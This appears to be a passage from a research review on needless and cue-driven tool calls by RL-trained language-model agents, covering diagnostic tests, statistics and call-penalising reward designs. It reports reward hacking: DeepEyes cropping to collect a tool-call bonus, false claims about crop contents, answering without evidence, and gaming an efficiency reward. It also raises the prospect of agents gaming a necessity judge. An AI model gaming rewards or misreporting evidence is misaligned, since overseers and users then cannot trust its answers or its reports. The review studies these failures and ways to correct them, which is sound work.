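Another likely cause of DeepEyes's frequent cropping is a bonus that, according to *FaithEyes*, the model received in training whenever a correct answer included a tool call. This makes the cropping closer to reward hacking than to an accidental habit.

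The increase in DeepEyes's false claims during training is the best candidate for a learned spurious correlation. Zhao and colleagues found that the claims became more common until they no longer depended on what the crop showed. The feature would be the arrival of a crop, and the behaviour would be a statement about its contents, so the finding concerns how the agent reads a result, not why it calls the tool. A stronger test would vary the share of good crops during training and measure whether the frequency of false claims changed with it.

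The preference for web search might be another case. According to *Proof-of-Use*, web searches earned reward early in training, so the agent used them more and tried other tools less. The correlation would be spurious if those other tools would have worked as well on the same questions, but the researchers did not test this on individual questions.

### Unused calls as checks

An unused call may do no harm, or it may serve as a check on an answer the model already has. Such a check may be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check should change only 10% of its answers. The important evidence is how the agent responds when the result contradicts its answer or is obviously irrelevant.

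Some agents do respond to altered crops. When Hou and colleagues replaced crops with random ones, CodeV changed its next action in 44.5% of cases and its final answer in 8.9%. An agent that looked again and then confirmed its answer might behave this way. DeepEyes changed its next action in only 0.5% of cases, so it can hardly have used its crops as checks. In Zhao and colleagues' test, CodeV flagged the target as missing from 99.3% of bad crops but also from 87.9% of good ones, so its flags weren't very informative. FaithTwI's rates were 97.8% and 8.7%, which made its flags a much better sign of a bad crop.

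A search that finds no evidence should make an agent less willing to answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that training with Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 method made a model more willing to answer without evidence. When the researchers deleted the evidence for a question, the starting model declined to answer 47% of the time, but after 100 steps of training it declined only 3% to 14% of the time. The reward gave a wrong answer the same score as no answer, which favours the bias towards acting described earlier. The researchers also found that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that their main weakness was stopping too soon. When eight pages repeated a claim, only 20% to 31% of rollouts reached the primary evidence, compared with 53% to 72% when one page repeated it.

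Unused calls also cost money and take time. Wang, Xing and colleagues found that responses and tool results on HR-Bench 4K together averaged about 15,500 tokens per question for DeepEyes, 22,500 for CodeV and 12,600 for FaithEyes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on those questions, DeepEyes scored 74.5% with the tool and 73.9% without it. It would have used some of the tokens anyway, but the rest improved its accuracy very little. None of these studies measured the delay in seconds, but the model has to wait for the result of each call, and the waits add up when calls run one after another.

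The harm is greater if people treat the tool's result as the reason for the answer. A user may reject a correct answer after inspecting an irrelevant crop, or trust a wrong one after seeing only that the agent zoomed in. Citations carry the same risk. If an agent settles on an answer and then attaches a source it did not use, the reader cannot tell from the citation whether the source could have changed the answer.

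## Measuring and correcting cue-driven tool use

Cue-driven calls, general overuse and ignored results need different corrections, and a developer can tell them apart with four tests.

### Four tests

The first test measures the cue effect on paired prompts that differ only in the cue. The developer keeps the system prompt, tool list, temperature and number of samples the same. The questions should include some that the agent can answer without the tool and some that it cannot, because a correction may affect the two kinds differently.

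Two controls help interpret a cue's effect. A meaningless tag of the same length in the same position shows whether any odd text would have the same effect. A model given the same training without the cue shows how much of the effect comes from training with it. Yang and colleagues trained one model with a notebook header on factual questions and another without cues. The header raised DeepMath searches by 3.5 points in the first model and lowered them by 2.2 points in the second, so training with the header made a difference of 5.7 points.

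The second test removes the tool. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this during training by forbidding tools in the prompt and refusing to run any calls the model still makes. The same method works for testing. If accuracy doesn't fall, the calls were probably unnecessary. If it does, the agent may have needed the tool, or it may never have learned to work without one, like the calculator-trained model in the student project. Running the starting model without the tool as well helps distinguish these two explanations, because if the trained agent does worse, it has become dependent on the tool.

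In the third test, the agent keeps its tool but receives an irrelevant result of similar length and format. If its answers stay the same, they did not depend on what the tool returned. Some agents notice the bad result and call the tool again, so the developer should count repeated calls separately from changed answers.

The fourth test repeats the others across several checkpoints and training seeds. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted habits throughout training. A cue effect already present in the starting model has a different origin from one that appears after 20 updates.

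| Effect of the cue on calls | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy after an irrelevant result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls rise | Same | Same | The cue triggers needless calls |
| None, and calls are frequent | Same | Same | General overuse |
| Calls rise | Same | Lower | The calls are needless and the agent trusts bad results |
| None | Lower | Lower | The task needs the tool |
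| Calls rise | Lower | Lower | The tool helps, and the agent underuses it without the cue |
| Either | Lower | Same | The agent depends on making the call, or copes badly when the tool is missing |

The searches on tagged arithmetic probably belong in the first row, although Yang and colleagues did not remove the tool or replace its results.

### Sampling error and training seeds

In the notebook-header experiment, the search rates were 5.3% with the cue and 1.8% without it. Suppose each rate came from 500 questions. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary with a new sample of questions, is

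$$\sqrt{\frac{0.053 \times 0.947}{500} + \frac{0.018 \times 0.982}{500}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The difference of 3.5 points is three times as large, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.8 points. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

This formula treats the two sets of questions as independent. With paired prompts the standard error is usually smaller, and here it would be as low as 0.8 if the cue never removed a search. Taking several samples per question also reduces it, but eight samples for each of 500 questions are not 4,000 independent observations. The developer should average the samples for each question, then calculate the error across questions.

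None of this accounts for the training seed. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary if the same model answered new questions, but a new training run would produce a different model. Suppose three runs gave cue effects of 3.5, 0.4 and 1.8 points. Their average is 1.9, but with only three runs the 95% interval extends from −2.0 to 5.8, so the true average could be zero. If three runs gave 39, 31 and 35 points, the interval would be about 25 to 45, well above zero. Yang and colleagues had one run per condition, so a small effect such as 3.5 points could still be due to the seed.

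### Breaking the link in the data

If the developer knows the cue, the easiest correction is to remove it from the training prompts or add it at random to questions of every kind. In the sweep by Yang and colleagues, a cue paired with search on only half of its prompts had an effect of about two points at most.

Randomising the tags works best before an agent learns to search in response to them, because later training with random tags does little to remove searches that don't lower the agent's reward. A developer who finds this habit in a finished agent can retrain from an earlier checkpoint with randomised tags, or penalise search calls in the reward.

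### Penalising the habit

Soubki and colleagues suggest a penalty for unwanted habits but did not test it. Deciding what to penalise is difficult because the cue effect is measured by comparing two prompts, while a penalty has to apply to a single rollout.

A developer might instead penalise every search on a tagged prompt. That would discourage needless searches on arithmetic, but it would also discourage useful searches on factual questions, and the tag could become a cue for not searching. The penalty has to depend on whether the search was necessary. Researchers have tried to avoid that judgement by penalising every tool call.

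### Charging for every call

The effect of a fixed penalty on tool calls is easiest to see in a toy environment without a language model. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project, Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters to choose between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. Without a tool, the network answered correctly 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. The right tool raised all three rates to about 100%, so a useful call added an average of about 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 points, depending on difficulty.

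With no penalty on tool calls, the agent averaged 1.32 calls per task and was right 99.7% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, it averaged 1.00 and was right 98.5% of the time. As the penalty rose, the agent stopped using tools on easy tasks first, then on medium ones. At a penalty of 1.0 it made no calls, and its accuracy fell to 53.5%. Srinivasan counted underuse on 19% of tasks at the 0.05 penalty, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the skipped calls would have helped little.

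Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, charge for calls relative to the fewest that have produced a right answer to the same question. If $n$ is that minimum and $m$ is the number of calls in the current rollout, the GRPO version of their reward for a right answer can be written as

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = n = 0 \\ \cos\dfrac{m\pi}{2m + c} & \text{if } n = 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ \sin\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n} & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

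The constant $c$ was 4 in the search experiments. If some rollout has answered the question correctly without searching, a right answer with one search earns 0.87 and one with four searches earns 0.5. If every right answer so far has used at least one search, a right answer with one search earns 1 and one with two searches earns 0.87.

A wrong answer gets no reward, however few tool calls the model makes. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the score for few calls to the score for correctness, but the model then increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

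The reward cut searches on Natural Questions by 68%, from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, for a seven-billion-parameter model trained by PPO, and accuracy stayed within half a point. A three-billion-parameter model lost nearly five points of accuracy on the same questions. The larger model's average accuracy barely moved, but compared with the usual training, it gained right answers on 6.5% of these questions and lost them on 6.9%. Some of these changes are due to chance, but a developer should check whether the lost questions were ones that needed a search.

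Other results are less favourable to fixed penalties. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a fixed penalty per search. Searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than with a reward for answers alone, and training collapsed at around update 250. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that tool calls fall quickly under an efficiency reward with every method tested, but accuracy often becomes lower or less stable.

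Not penalizing tool calls also causes problems. *What Broke & Why* describes agents that issued many redundant queries when the reward did not discourage them, with no gain in accuracy. Someone who tracked only the number of searches could mistake this for thoroughness.

### Why a small charge can have a large effect

A small penalty on tool calls, like a judge's rating, determines the advantages when every answer in a group is right. Suppose two of eight correct rollouts made one call each, and the penalty is 0.05 per call. Those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, the same as if the two had been wrong. A penalty of 0.005 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

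Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call this "sign reversal", since right answers receive negative advantages. That may be what a developer wants if the call was the only flaw, but the update also lowers the probability of all the sound reasoning in the same rollout. They calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, then limit the second:

$$A = A_{\text{acc}} + \beta \operatorname{clip}\left(A_{\text{eff}},\ -\delta|A_{\text{acc}}| - \eta,\ \delta|A_{\text{acc}}| + \eta\right)$$

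The efficiency term applies only to right answers. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.99$, a right answer with a correctness advantage of 0.58 can lose about 0.52 to the efficiency term, plus a small amount set by $\eta$. In a group where every answer is right, the correctness advantage is zero, so the efficiency term can still give a right answer with many tool calls a small negative advantage, at most $\beta\eta$ in magnitude.

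An evaluation metric can also contain an implicit trade-off between tool calls and accuracy. *CARE-PO* (2026) evaluates agents with a score that combines success rate and average number of calls. At one operating point, with 39.8% success and 3.42 calls per task, making one fewer call per task improves the score as much as a 2.4-point increase in success rate. Developers may not accept that trade-off, so they should calculate it before using such a score to choose a model.

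### Charging more when the question is easy

Several newer methods estimate whether a question needs the tool and charge accordingly. The simplest guide is how often the model gets the question right. Fang and Sun charge for calls only if more than a fifth of the rollouts are right. Chen and colleagues use a sliding scale:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}\right] r$$

Here $d$ is the share of rollouts that are wrong, $c$ is the number of calls and $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout. One extra call cuts the reward for a correct answer from 1 to about 0.53 if 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, but only to 0.92 if two are.

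Success rate alone can't show whether the tool caused the success, so Chen and colleagues require at least two of the 16 rollouts to avoid tools. They found that existing methods produced very few such rollouts on their own, and Tang and colleagues saw them almost disappear by the 50th update when only answers were rewarded. *Beacon* (2026), which trains an image agent, gives full credit to correct answers reached with code if no rollout without code is correct. Under such a rule, an agent that always uses its tool would never lose credit for doing so unless training forces some attempts without it.

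Tang and colleagues make the comparison more explicit by running one group of rollouts with search and another without. If at least two rollouts without search are right, they treat the question as not needing search and penalize every search on it. If none are right without search but some are right with it, they penalize only searches beyond the fewest used in a correct rollout. They don't penalize searches in unclear cases. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers and begin only once accuracy has stopped improving.

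The timing of the search penalty and the fresh comparison both mattered. With a three-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 45.8% on average, compared with 40.9% when the penalty applied from the start and 42.8% when the labels were set once before training. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at update 100 to 24.3% at update 300.

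The table compares results for seven-billion-parameter models, except in the second row. The baselines are comparable agents trained without a charge for calls.

| Method and test | Calls per question, baseline | Calls with the charge | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions, 3 billion parameters | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
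| Fang and Sun, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.02 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Fang and Sun, AMC23 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.01 | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, seven question sets | 1.25 | 0.97 | 42.9% | 48.7% |

The two GSM8K rows show that similar methods can differ greatly on problems where tool calls are most obviously unnecessary. Before training with tools, Chen and colleagues' model solved 90.2% of these arithmetic problems without them. After training, it still made about one call per problem, and most of the reduction in calls was on factual questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current tests concentrate on hard problems and that measuring unnecessary calls would require a set of problems ranging from easy to hard.

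None of these methods was tested with a planted cue. They should discourage cue-driven searches on easy questions, because those searches would lower the reward, but no result here shows how much of a cue effect would remain. The direct evidence comes from a reward that grades each call.

### The tool-necessity reward

Yang and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5 Nano, grade whether each tool call during training was necessary. The judge received the question, the type of tool and the text of the call. They told the judge to count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without the tool. Calls for trivial arithmetic, formatting or double-checking did not count. The judge was to ignore whether the query itself looked reasonable, so a well-written web search on a mathematics problem was still unnecessary.

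Each unnecessary call cost half a point:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,k$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is the number of calls judged unnecessary. A right answer with one unnecessary call earns 0.5. With two it earns 0, and with three it earns less than a wrong answer with no calls. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so the agent could not collect points by making more of them. With a bonus of 0.1 for each call that matched the task, Srinivasan's toy agent made 8.1 calls per task and still answered 98% correctly.

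The cue effects on mathematics almost vanished:

| Cue | Effect on DeepMath searches, without / with the new reward | Effect on GSM8K searches, without / with | Accuracy on cued GSM8K, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | +19.9 / 0.0 | +39.2 / 0.0 | 83.0% / 92.8% |
| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 / 0.0 | +9.5 / +0.3 | 81.6% / 91.8% |
| REFERENCE tag | +7.7 / +0.2 | +20.1 / +0.1 | 86.4% / 92.0% |

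Accuracy on cued DeepMath problems also rose, by two to six points. Without the cue, results were mixed but mostly as good as before. The largest drop was on GSM8K, from 93.4% to 89.2%. Reductions of 20 or 39 points are too large to dismiss as noise, even from single runs.

### What the mathematics results leave open

Yang and colleagues report no results on factual questions under this reward. On mathematics, the agent hardly searched, with or without the cue. It could have learned when to search, or it could have stopped searching altogether, so the paper does not show that the agent still searched when it needed to.

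Suppose a developer tests an agent on 500 arithmetic problems that contain the cue and 500 factual questions it can rarely answer without searching.

| Questions on which the agent searches | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, search not needed | 115 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Factual, search needed | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

The correction prevents all 115 needless searches but also 150 needed ones. A test on arithmetic alone would show complete success, and the 47% drop in total searches would look like an efficiency gain. If the agent answers 80% of the factual questions correctly when it searches and 30% when it doesn't, its accuracy on them falls from 75% to 60%, a loss of 75 correct answers.

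Such a loss is possible because the judge's question refers to "a competent model", and a small agent may not know facts that a stronger model does. Cheng and colleagues instead measure tool necessity relative to a particular model. Suppose that searching raises an agent's chance of a right answer from 50% to 70%, and that the judge wrongly marks 40% of those searches as unnecessary. With a penalty of 0.5 for each marked search, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which cancels the benefit of searching. If the judge wrongly marks more than 40%, the agent gets more reward by guessing.

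Excluding double-checking is also debatable. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve users, found that when two attempts differed only in the number of tool calls, people's votes split exactly evenly between fewer calls and more. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, but others checked that a plan was feasible or met the user's constraints.

### Grading the searches that an agent skips

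One remedy is to penalise missing searches as well as needless ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, have the agent write its reasoning as separate steps, each with or without a search. For a step with a search, they give the same query to the model as a question without any search results. If another model judges that the two answers agree, the search was needless. For a step without a search, a judge checks the facts and logic, and an error counts as a missing search. A rollout with a right answer in the right format then earns

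$$r = 1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

They also tried grading only one kind of mistake, using a three-billion-parameter model:

| Steps that the reward graded | Accuracy | Needless, as a share of search steps | Wrong, as a share of steps without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Steps without search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
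| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Grading only searches made the agent search needlessly slightly less often, but it more often went without a search and got a step wrong. This is a milder version of the loss in the invented example. Most of the gain in accuracy came from grading the steps without a search. The last two rows are too close to rank with confidence.

Step-level grading also takes more work than grading answers. For each search, Wu and colleagues' method needs an extra answer from the model and a judgement, and it needs a judgement for every other step. Yang and colleagues' method needs one judgement per tool call. The comparison by Tang and colleagues doesn't need a judge to decide whether search is necessary, but it adds a group of rollouts without search for every question.

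### When to accept a correction

A developer should set the criteria for a successful correction before seeing the results. The first criterion is that needless calls fall both with and without the cue, because the cue effect would be zero if the habit had spread equally to both cases. If the corrected agent makes no needless calls on 500 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

The second criterion is that the model still calls the tool when it needs to. The developer identifies the questions that need the tool by running the current model with and without it, then chooses the largest acceptable drop in the call rate on those questions. Five hundred questions may be too few to test this. If the call rate falls from 90% to 88%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of almost six points to a gain of almost two. With 2,000 questions, it would run from a loss of about four points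 to almost no loss. The drop in accuracy on the same questions needs its own limit, since the model can learn to write worse queries while calling the tool as often as before.

Third, the correction should also work for cues that weren't used in it. Yang and colleagues tested each model with the cue from its own training, so it is unclear whether the necessity reward would protect against other cues. New tests should vary the tag's wording and position, and include natural features such as prompt templates and the order of the tools. Some cues are deliberate, such as the tags *CARE-PO* trains agents to respond to, which set effort to low or high. A developer who adds such a control should check that the low setting doesn't suppress necessary tool calls.

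Finally, the agent must not have learned a new habit from the judge. The judge in Yang and colleagues' method reads the text of each call, so an agent might learn to write queries that sound necessary. It might also move its needless calls to another tool, or pack several queries into one. Under a reward like Wu and colleagues', it could add trivial correct steps to raise its share of good ones. None of these papers reports such behaviour, but a habit learned from a reward can persist after the reward is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an image agent that was first rewarded for using tools. After that reward was removed, it still made three to five calls per question, compared with about one for an agent trained only on accuracy.

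The judge that supplied the reward should not also decide whether the correction worked. Wu and colleagues report that only 2.3% of their best model's searches were needless. When Tang and colleagues tested an agent trained with the same method, it searched on every question that it could have answered without searching. The first figure is per query and the second is per question, so they aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the first would have thought the problem almost solved. Removing the tool and testing whether the model can still answer gives a check that doesn't depend on the judge. If this check and the judge give different results for a call, the developer should read the transcript.
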